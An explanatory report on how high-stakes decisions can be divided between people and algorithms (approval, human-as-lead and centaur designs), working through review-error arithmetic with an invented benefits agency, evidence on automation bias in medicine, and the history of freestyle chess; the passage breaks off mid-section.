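# Who should lead high-stakes decisions made with AI: human approval, human leadership and centaur teams

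## Three ways to share a decision between a person and an algorithm

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices, employers and armies now decide many cases with the help of algorithms. Some algorithms produce a risk score, an estimate of how likely an outcome is in one case. A judge passing sentence may see a score for how likely the defendant is to reoffend. At a bank, software flags a payment as suspicious, and an analyst confirms the flag or releases the payment.

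Organisations can choose among three designs for dividing a decision between a person and an algorithm. In human-in-the-loop approval, the machine proposes a decision and a person must accept or reject it before it takes effect. In human-as-lead, a person frames the question, judges the case and can redirect the work, while the machine provides information or counterarguments. A centaur team follows a set procedure to combine the judgments of a person and an algorithm or to split the tasks between them.

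The designs differ in accuracy and in who can answer for a wrong decision. An accurate design may still leave nobody able to explain a refusal to the person who received it.

### The steps of a decision

An invented agency has to decide 1,000 claims for disability benefit. Its software reads each file and gives it a risk score, the estimated percentage chance that a full examination would find the claimant not entitled. The agency also employs human examiners.

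Before anyone can decide a claim, someone has to frame the question. The legal question may be whether the claimant is able to work, but software trained on old files may in effect estimate whether past examiners would have refused the claim. The two answers differ wherever past examiners were wrong. The next step is to gather evidence from forms, medical records and perhaps an interview. Scoring turns the evidence into an estimate, and a threshold turns the estimate into a proposed action, such as refusing the claim if the estimate is above 50 per cent.

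The right threshold for refusing a claim depends on which mistake the agency thinks is worse, and by how much. Suppose that refusing an entitled claimant does harm R, that paying an unentitled one does harm G, and that each score p is an accurate probability that the claimant is not entitled. Refusal then has the lower expected harm when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × R, or equivalently when p is greater than R / (R + G). An agency that counts the two errors as equally bad should refuse above 50 per cent. If it counts a wrongful refusal as three times as bad, it should refuse only above 75 per cent, so claimants who score between 50 and 75 per cent get the benefit instead of a refusal.

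Someone then decides the case. A person may override the machine by deciding against its recommendation. Afterwards someone has to answer for the result by giving the claimant reasons, defending the decision on appeal and correcting mistakes.

Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, sorts arrangements in much the same way, by who frames the problem, generates options, challenges them, redirects the work, decides and answers for the outcome. Jadad applies these questions to one decision or function at a time rather than to a whole organisation. That is sensible, since the same agency might automate its appointment letters and leave appeals entirely to people.

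### Who does what under each design

The table assigns the steps for the claims agency and includes two limiting cases. Under full automation, no person handles an individual claim, and under after-the-fact monitoring, a reviewer looks only at decisions that have already been issued.

| Step | Full automation | After-the-fact monitoring | Approval | Human-as-lead | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
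| Framing the question | Managers, in advance | Managers, in advance | Managers, in advance | Examiner, within the law | Managers, in advance |
| Gathering evidence | Machine | Machine | Machine | Examiner, with the machine's help | Both |
| Scoring | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, as one input | Machine, examiner or both |
| Setting the threshold | Managers | Managers | Managers | No binding threshold | Managers, within the procedure |
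| Deciding the case | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, examiner accepts or rejects | Examiner | Follows from the procedure |
| Overriding | Nobody | Nobody in time; reviewer can correct the handling of later claims | Examiner, before the decision takes effect | Examiner, at any point | Only where the procedure allows |
| Answering for the result | Agency | Agency | Examiner and agency | Examiner and agency | Agency, and examiner for their own share |

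The last row gives only the formal position. An examiner whose name is on a refusal may not be able to explain it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a causal test for telling approval from monitoring. A human is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is "on the loop" if decisions go out by default and the person can stop or change them. The two are adjacent on an older scale of automation levels, where at one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto. The difference would matter a good deal at the claims agency. If all the examiners fell ill, claims would pile up undecided under an approval rule, but under a 24-hour veto window 1,000 decisions would go out unread.

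A person on the loop can also step in at different times. Someone who watches decisions live can still stop one, while a reviewer who reads last week's logs can only change how the system treats future claims. Baum and Laux call this later review asynchronous. If the agency holds the letters until the weekly review is over, they count the arrangement as synchronous, however long the delay, because the reviewer can still act before the decision takes effect. They add an anticipatory form, in which people set limits on the system's behaviour beforehand and revise them with experience.

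Under both approval and human-as-lead, no claim is settled without an examiner, so the gate test does not distinguish them. They differ higher up in the table. An approving examiner receives a file that managers and software have already framed, scored and sorted, and can say yes or no to it. A leading examiner can decide that the file addresses the wrong question, order another medical report, or ignore the score. Baum and Laux themselves note that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging it is in the loop but provides no oversight.

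Approval can therefore gradually become a minotaur arrangement, where the machine directs the work and people carry it out, supervise it or handle exceptions. The mythical minotaur had a bull's head on a human body. Jadad takes the metaphor from Sparrow and Henschke, who used it in 2023 for military teams of people and uncrewed systems. Jadad's example is a hospital where AI triage sets the default order of patients and clinicians have limited power to override it.

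### The relatives of "human-as-lead"

"Human-as-lead" is not a settled term. The closest term is "AI in the loop". *AI in the Loop* (2022), a conference announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposed it as a replacement for "human in the loop". According to the announcement, practitioners use the older phrase for a model that runs with little human influence and occasionally consults a person.

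*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems in which the machine is in control from those in which a person is. When a person corrects the output of a system that recommends videos, the system still chooses what to show, so the human is in the machine's loop. In the contrasting case, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee. The software points out the diabetes and suggests a second look, but the physician decides whether the pain justifies the risk, and could treat the patient without the software. Natarajan and colleagues argue that model accuracy is a fair measure when the machine is in control, but that when a person is, the test should be the outcome the person and software are meant to produce together, such as the patient's health. By that standard, a claims agency whose examiners lead the decisions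 should count correct awards and refusals, because a more accurate score doesn't help if examiners misread it.

"Human in command" requires less than "AI in the loop" in one way, though it sounds stronger, because people can be in command of a system without leading each decision. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, called for a human-in-command approach in 2017. In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, rapporteur Catelijne Muller said that people should control "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines listed human-in-command beside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop as ways to achieve oversight. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, applies command to the whole system rather than to each case: officials who use AI to rank inspections define its purpose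 and limits, audit the results and can suspend it, while the system runs largely by itself. Managers of the claims agency could be in command in this sense while software decided all 1,000 claims. Human-as-lead requires a person to lead in each case, though it is harder to say what that takes in practice beyond a job title.

### The competing senses of "centaur"

The modern use of "centaur" comes from chess. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, trace the term's fame to freestyle chess, where people play with computer help, and to Garry Kasparov's remark that a weak player with a machine and a good process beat a strong computer alone. Later writers have used the word for quite different arrangements.

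For Jadad a centaur is human-led. It is one of five positions on a spectrum:

- **Pure Human:** AI stays out because it would make the outcome worse, as when a senior clinician talks through irreversible options with a cancer patient.
- **Centaur:** a human frames the problem, directs the work and keeps final authority, and AI supplies analysis or challenge.
- **Co-equal:** human and machine can each redirect the work, for example by changing what counts as evidence.
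- **Minotaur:** AI drives the work while humans supervise or handle exceptions.
- **Pure AI:** people stay out because they would make the outcome worse, as in high-frequency trading, which is too fast for human reactions.

Jadad warns that an organisation can drift from Centaur towards Minotaur as the system grows more capable and people challenge it less, even while the committees and signatures stay the same. The spectrum is a conceptual proposal with no data to support it, and Jadad acknowledges that its positions may not differ consistently in performance.

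*The Centaur and the Minotaur*, a discussion paper by Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew from Britain's Design Council, uses the two terms in nearly the same way. It distinguishes them by who frames the problem and generates the options. In one of its scenes, an architecture studio has built its shortlist around 200 facades that an AI tool generated. The architects still choose, but a junior colleague who wants the team to consider how people use the square after school would have to reopen work that the team regards as finished.

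Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, use "centaur" to describe a style of working. They watched 244 consultants work on a business problem with GPT-4. About 14 per cent were centaurs, who gave the AI selected subtasks and kept control of what to do and how to do it. Another 60 per cent, the "cyborgs", worked in constant dialogue with the AI, and 27 per cent handed over the entire workflow. The centaurs reached the right answer most often, but the consultants chose their own styles, so the result may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

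Saghafian and Idan use "centaur" differently, for a model that has learned from human intuition. In one version, experts judge a sample of cases and a first model learns to predict their judgments. A second model learns from real outcomes, using those predictions as an extra input, and a constraint limits how much weight it can give them. Saghafian and Idan report that a model of this family, for transplant patients, did better than both the best algorithm and the best experts. If the claims agency built one, its examiners might rate a few hundred old files and never see a new claim, so this "centaur" could go in the full automation column of the table above.

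Because of these differences, evidence for one design may not support another. Jadad cites Saghafian and Idan for combinations "under human direction", but they describe their method as treating the person and the algorithm as equals, with neither given the lead in advance. Ramalingam and colleagues support the human-led design with the finding that centaur models outperform the best algorithm and the best human experts. Saghafian and Idan also report this result for the transplant model, but that model was trained on physicians' intuition, so it provides little evidence about decisions led by an official or a designer.

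Here "centaur" means that a fixed procedure combines the judgments of a person and an algorithm or divides the cases between them, the sense closest to Kasparov's emphasis on process. The claims agency would be running a centaur if an examiner and the software each rated a claim without seeing the other's rating and the agency averaged the two. It would also be running one if the software settled claims with very high or very low scores and examiners handled the rest. A rule that sends some cases to the machine and others to a person is called deferral, and Saghafian and Idan classify such splits as "human-in-the-loop". The centaurs described by Jadad, the Design Council paper, and Candelon and colleagues are mostly cases of human-as-lead, because a person rather than a fixed procedure directs the work.

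### Augmentation and synergy

A person and a machine can "work better together" in two senses. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it augmentation when the combination does better than the human alone, and synergy when it also does better than the AI alone.

In one experiment they discuss, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73 per cent. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69 per cent of the time. This is augmentation, because they did 14 percentage points better than people alone, but not synergy, because they did 4 points worse than the AI alone. At the same rates, the claims agency would decide 550 of its 1,000 claims correctly with examiners alone, 730 with software alone and 690 with both. The software would help the examiners, but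 involving them would mean 40 fewer correct decisions than using the software alone.

The hotel review result is fairly typical. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is the difference in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated this work to cover generative AI, using almost entirely different studies, and found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.35.

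These averages are better evidence about some designs than others. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input, as in the approval and human-as-lead designs. Only three experiments gave the human and the machine separate subtasks in advance, too few to show whether that kind of centaur team improves or worsens results. The 2026 update reports better results where there was some division of labour, but it describes this finding as exploratory because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

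The right comparison depends on what else the agency could do. If the law forbids it to refuse claims by software alone, it cannot choose the option that gets 730 decisions right, and raising examiners from 550 correct decisions to 690 is clearly an improvement. An agency that is free to automate would have to justify the 40 additional errors that come with keeping examiners by something other than accuracy, for instance that a claimant is owed a person who can answer for the refusal.

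## Human approval of machine decisions: what review catches and misses

Human approval makes the claims agency's decisions more accurate only if its examiners can tell the software's wrong proposals from the right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as the task of detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs. On this view, the examiner is a second test after the machine's and, like any test, misses some errors and raises some false alarms.

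### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The errors left after review are the machine's uncaught errors plus the reviewer's new ones:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the agency's software is wrong in 5 per cent of its 1,000 claims, and its examiners catch 40 per cent of the errors and overturn 3 per cent of the correct proposals. They correct 20 of the 50 wrong proposals but overturn 28 or 29 of the 950 correct ones. The agency ends up with 58 or 59 errors, compared with 50 without review. If the software errs in 20 per cent of claims, the same examiners correct 80 of 200 wrong proposals and overturn 24 of 800 correct ones, so review cuts the total from 200 errors to 144.

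Review reduces errors when the ones it removes, ec, outnumber the ones it adds, (1 − e)f. Setting the two equal gives the break-even point:

e = f / (c + f)

For these examiners it is 0.03 / 0.43, or about 7 per cent. If the agency improves its software past that point and keeps the same review, the review will start to make results worse. This is one possible explanation for Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two working alone. A model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly implies that readiness to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

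The break-even point changes greatly when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a wrongful refusal is again three times as bad as a wrongful payment, catching an error in a proposed refusal prevents a harm of 3, while overturning a correct refusal causes a harm of 1. The break-even point for checking refusals therefore falls to 0.03 / (3 × 0.40 + 0.03), about 2.4 per cent. For proposed awards the two harms are reversed, and the break-even point rises to 0.09 / (0.40 + 0.09), about 18 per cent. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of each kind of proposal, the agency should have examiners check the refusals and let the awards go out unreviewed. The calculation leaves out examiners' time and delay, which would raise both figures.

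The rates c and f also depend on how suspicious the examiner is, because a more suspicious examiner catches more errors but also overturns more correct proposals. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule from signal detection theory for how suspicious to be. If missing an error is as bad as overturning a correct proposal, the reviewer should overturn a proposal only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with a wrong proposal as with a right one, where β is the ratio of right proposals to wrong ones. For software with a 5 per cent error rate, β is 95 / 5, or 19. Under the usual bell-curve model, examiners who are only as perceptive as the agency's but follow this rule would catch just 16 per cent of errors and overturn about 0.4 per cent of correct proposals. They would overturn so few proposals that their work would look very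 much like rubber-stamping to an outsider, but they would leave 46 errors, slightly fewer than the software alone.

### Sign-off at the end and involvement during the work

The formula describes a single check on finished work, but organisations also use "human in the loop" for people who take part earlier. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate these arrangements with a device from the theory of computation, a machine that can pause and put a question to an outside "oracle". In their version the oracle is a person, and a question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs. This gives three types:

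- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** the machine asks exactly one real question, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can change what it does next.

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can take or ignore the one route offered is doing a trivial form of monitoring, and a driver who picks from a list of routes performs an endpoint action. In the involved version, the driver says she wants to visit her sibling and answers questions about timing and luggage, and the planner may suggest a train instead.

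At the claims agency, an examiner who can hold back a refusal letter but not replace it would be a trivial monitor. One who can turn the refusal into an award performs an endpoint action. One who can strike out an outdated medical record, order a new score and then ask for an interview is involved.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for risky decisions because it gives a person more chances to notice a problem and bring in their own values. But it may also leave nobody able to tell afterwards whose contribution caused a failure. Their argument is based on what a machine could compute with a given oracle, not on measured errors. They concede that people do not behave like abstract oracles. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are formally equivalent to one choice among more than a million options, which no person could make. They also expect long exchanges to tire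 people and let biases build up. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether involvement raises c.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" hides which arrangement is meant. The term comes from robotics, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to motors, so an operator in the loop controls the machine. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means passing on information, usually without expecting the colleague to act. A company's claim can be true in the everyday sense and still reassure customers who understand it in the engineering sense. Wilson and colleagues compare this to greenwashing. They advise asking whether the phrase refers to training a system or to making decisions with it, what effect the person has on the decisions, and what evidence there is of that effect.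 For an approval rule, good evidence would include estimates of c and f. The distinction also matters in law, because some legal tests depend on whether a review was meaningful.

### How often people catch wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by deliberately showing people wrong outputs, which also gives a rough value for c.

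In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale for breast images. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists did so 20 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 46 per cent.

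With these figures, the formula gives a c of between 20 and 46 per cent and an f of nearly 20 per cent. At the experiment's error rate of 30 per cent, the inexperienced radiologists would finish with errors in about 38 per cent of cases and the very experienced in about 29 per cent. Only the very experienced group would do better than the suggestions, and only slightly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of clinical AI, points out that the system was simulated, that it erred far more often than tools in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but these limitations make it a poor guide to how often they follow them in the clinic.

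Expertise seems to protect people more on some tasks than on others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings showed aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of those scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

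Reviewers can also miss problems that the machine fails to flag. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. Similarly, a wrong award at the claims agency may be hard to catch because a low risk score gives the examiner nothing to look into.

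### When the machine gets worse

The agency might keep its examiners as insurance, accepting a few extra errors while the software works in return for protection if it breaks down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a randomised trial. The 48 participants, described as physicians although 37.5 per cent were final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. During the trial, its recommendations were right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

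Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they judged a recording. The other half had to judge the recording first, and could revise their judgment after seeing the recommendation. The researchers expected this second procedure, which psychologists call "cognitive forcing", to help people spot and override bad recommendations.

Across both arms, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. If participants had copied the AI in the first block, they would have scored 90 per cent, so their review nearly doubled the error rate. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided judgments of participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer. Those unaided judgments stayed about equally accurate throughout, so people were abandoning right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

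Judging before seeing the AI's output did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's output first. This is not enough evidence to conclude that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the two groups did not differ significantly over the whole trial. But the trial does not support judging first, which many guidelines recommend.

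Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability after the experiment, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants who judged first lost confidence in their own initial judgments sooner than they lost trust in the AI, even though their accuracy had not dropped. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system led people to doubt themselves.

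The malfunction was extreme. The AI got worse within a single session, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so it is impossible to tell how much of the final drop came from the wrong recommendations alone. The mismatched pictures should have been another clue that the AI was malfunctioning. A real fault may be subtler, and a hospital doctor would have less time but more information about the patient.

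Physicians may fail to notice an AI's error even when they see how each case turns out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments in which an AI classified 60 fictitious patients as highly or weakly sensitive to a new drug. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because recovery rates were the same in both groups.

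| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Weakly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "weakly sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

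In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from nearly half of the patients in the "weakly sensitive" group. Neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability measurably affected how they treated patients. In the second experiment, they came to believe that an ineffective drug worked.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had good reason to defer to the classification. The disease was invented, so they had no other knowledge to draw on, and doctors are generally right to follow an established classification. Deferring to it at the start was sensible, but that does not explain the ratings at the end, when 60 recorded outcomes were available. In practice, however, a physician would also know the patient's history and might have heard whether the system was still experimental.

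### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is that the reviewer often has no evidence independent of the machine. In the second of Vinas and colleagues' experiments, physicians left on average only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they saw many recoveries after treatment but had little to compare them with. An examiner who never learns what happened to the people the agency refused has even less basis for comparison. Chiodo and colleagues give a starker example, the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. A guard went up to the wrong attic, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

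People may also defer to machines because they tend to defer to advice in general. Sánchez cites an experiment in which Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If that holds generally, warning people about AI in particular will not remove the problem.

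The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people become less vigilant when a system seldom fails. An examiner at the agency with 20 claims a day and software that errs in 5 per cent of them would see one wrong proposal a day on average, with nothing to mark it out. Frequent false alarms can have a similar effect. In 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms through an AI security scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, even though staff made a second check of anyone it flagged. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that staff may have grown tired and stopped believing the scanner after searching many harmless visitors. Permission prompts from AI agents, which can arrive far faster than benefit claims, encourage the same inattention.

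Employers can also weaken human review. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients repayment demands based on automated data matching, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. Their performance targets were based on the number of notices issued, so checking carefully counted against them.

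Reviewers may also share the faults they are supposed to correct. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. In the formula, c can be close to zero for errors that the reviewer does not regard as errors.

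### Do the remedies work?

General training in AI may not be enough to stop reviewers from accepting a system's errors. Sánchez reports a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice from a language model with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the model's unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors. EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's own failures during training, and refers to research in which this reduced automation bias. For the claims agency, this would mean practising on old files that the software got wrong.

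The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

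Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6 per cent with the bare output. With the ranked list, they followed the wrong first choice in 80 per cent of such cases. The benefit of the reasoning may have come mostly from a greater willingness to accept correct diagnoses, which lowers f and leaves c unchanged. GPT-4 was wrong on at most seven of the 20 cases in any format, so these percentages could shift with a different set of cases. EDPS cites an earlier experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy when they came with simple, easily understood explanations.

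Airports keep baggage screeners alert with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. EDPS suggests that similar checks could keep the reviewers of automated decisions engaged. Planting errors would also let the claims agency measure c, which it cannot learn from live cases because nobody knows about the errors that examiners miss. If the agency planted 50 wrong proposals and examiners caught 20, it could estimate c at 40 per cent, give or take about 14 points. It would have to remove the planted files before any letters went out, and too many of them might teach examiners to overturn correct proposals. Planted errors also test only for kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

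Some failures are visible only across many cases. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had used it routinely without noticing, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice when a system deteriorates.

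The override rate is the easiest figure for managers to monitor, but they can learn little from it alone. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time. EDPS cites this as a reason to question whether the officers were exercising their own judgment. If the software errs in 5 per cent of claims, the claims agency's examiners would also follow it about 95 per cent of the time. They would override it in 48 or 49 of the 1,000 claims, and more than half of those overrides would be mistakes. Sánchez proposes override rates as a possible safety indicator, but warns that a rate near zero could mean blind acceptance, an accurate model or easy cases.

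A more informative check is to have someone decide a random sample of the accepted proposals afresh, without seeing the software's output. If the software errs in 5 per cent of claims, a sample of 200 accepted proposals would contain about six errors. If the error rate rose to 20 per cent, the same sample would contain about 27, and managers would notice the difference even if no single examiner had. EDPS points out that such sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect. An agency that found 27 errors would therefore also have to reopen the files outside the sample, since most of the wrongly decided claims would be among them.

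## Centaurs: combining human and machine judgments so that errors cancel

An examiner who approves a machine's proposal sees it first and often shares its mistakes. A centaur team can outperform both the person and the machine if the two tend to make mistakes on different cases and the team's fixed procedure uses this difference. The idea became well known largely through an online chess tournament.

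### Freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion when computers overtook people at the game, proposed that humans and computers play as partners. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the first such match, which he played against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in Spain in 1998. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With a computer beside each player, they drew 3–3. According to Kasparov, the computers kept both men from making tactical blunders, which cancelled his advantage in calculation.

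In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which entrants could use any help they liked. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who played as "ZackS" with three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their ratings were 1685 and 1398, and their opponents included grandmasters rated 1,000 points higher. A player that far behind would almost never win a game unaided. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a strong human colleague, by 2.5 to 1.5. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was eliminated before the quarter-finals.

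Kasparov concluded from this result that the amateurs' process had beaten both strong computers and strong players who used machines with an inferior process.

The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually started with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from agreement among their chess programs (engines). Each man explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones on different engines. They knew how each engine evaluated certain types of position, and they had prepared their openings thoroughly. They won one game in the final, with an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of practice games, and they were still following their preparation at move 17. At move 23 almost every engine recommended a pawn move. They moved the queen instead, because they thought Dobrov would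 then have to misplace his own queen to carry out his only sensible plan.

In this report's terms, this was closer to human-as-lead than to a centaur. Cramton and Stephen had good working habits but no fixed rule for settling a disagreement. In an earlier match, they argued over a move, missed the best one and failed to take advantage of a promising position.

The evidence for Kasparov's lesson is thin. The final consisted of one win and three draws, and the teams differed in preparation, hardware and playing strength as well as process. Nobody had measured any team's process before the games, so "better process" partly just means whatever the winners did. Four days before the amateurs won, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. The following year,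 a team driven by Hydra won the second tournament.

By the sixth tournament, in June 2007, the advantage of having a person on the team was hard to see. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that an engine playing alone on 32 processors came first of 112 entrants in the main event. An entry called ZackS finished 54th. About half of the entrants let their engines play automatically, and five of the ten finalists were engines alone. If human guidance still helped a lot, the guided teams should have taken more than half of the places in the final, though this comparison is rough because the entrants used different hardware. However, no engine playing alone had yet won a final.

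A statistical comparison suggests that humans contributed a little in this period. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later engine to grade 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's preferred moves. However, engines alone produced slightly more than half of the top performances when ranked by average error size. Many of the engines' best results came from matches with more thinking time, which may explain this.

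The human contribution then shrank. In the freestyle years, a person's main job was often to decide which engine to trust when the engines disagreed. According to *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), a program now makes that choice too.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and may use engines, is the nearest thing to freestyle chess today. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how a world champion could once improve on the engines' choices. In one game, engines favoured a line that kept an extra pawn but let the defender set up a blockade and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different ending, too far ahead for the engines to evaluate, and won. Neural-network engines have since removed most such chances. Edwards took the 32nd world title with only two wins, one of them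 from a clerical error.

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that around 98 per cent of games in many correspondence chess tournaments are drawn. Organisers have begun testing a scoring system that rewards a player who draws with more material on the board. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) records that 54 per cent of the games in the current world championship final had finished by August 2026, all of them drawn. Hardly any player can now add enough to beat an opponent with similar engines, although the draws alone do not prove that players add nothing, since equal contributions on both sides would also cancel out.

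Chess is an unfavourable case for people in one respect, because the player and the engine both have complete information about the position. An examiner at the claims agency may learn something in an interview that is not in the software's file.

### Why a weaker judge can still help

Suppose the claims agency wants to know how many hours a day a claimant can work. The software's and an examiner's estimates are both right on average, but the spread (standard deviation) of their errors is 1 hour for the software and 1.5 hours for the examiner. An average of the two estimates can still be closer to the truth than the software's estimate alone, because when the software's estimate is too high, the examiner's may well be too low.

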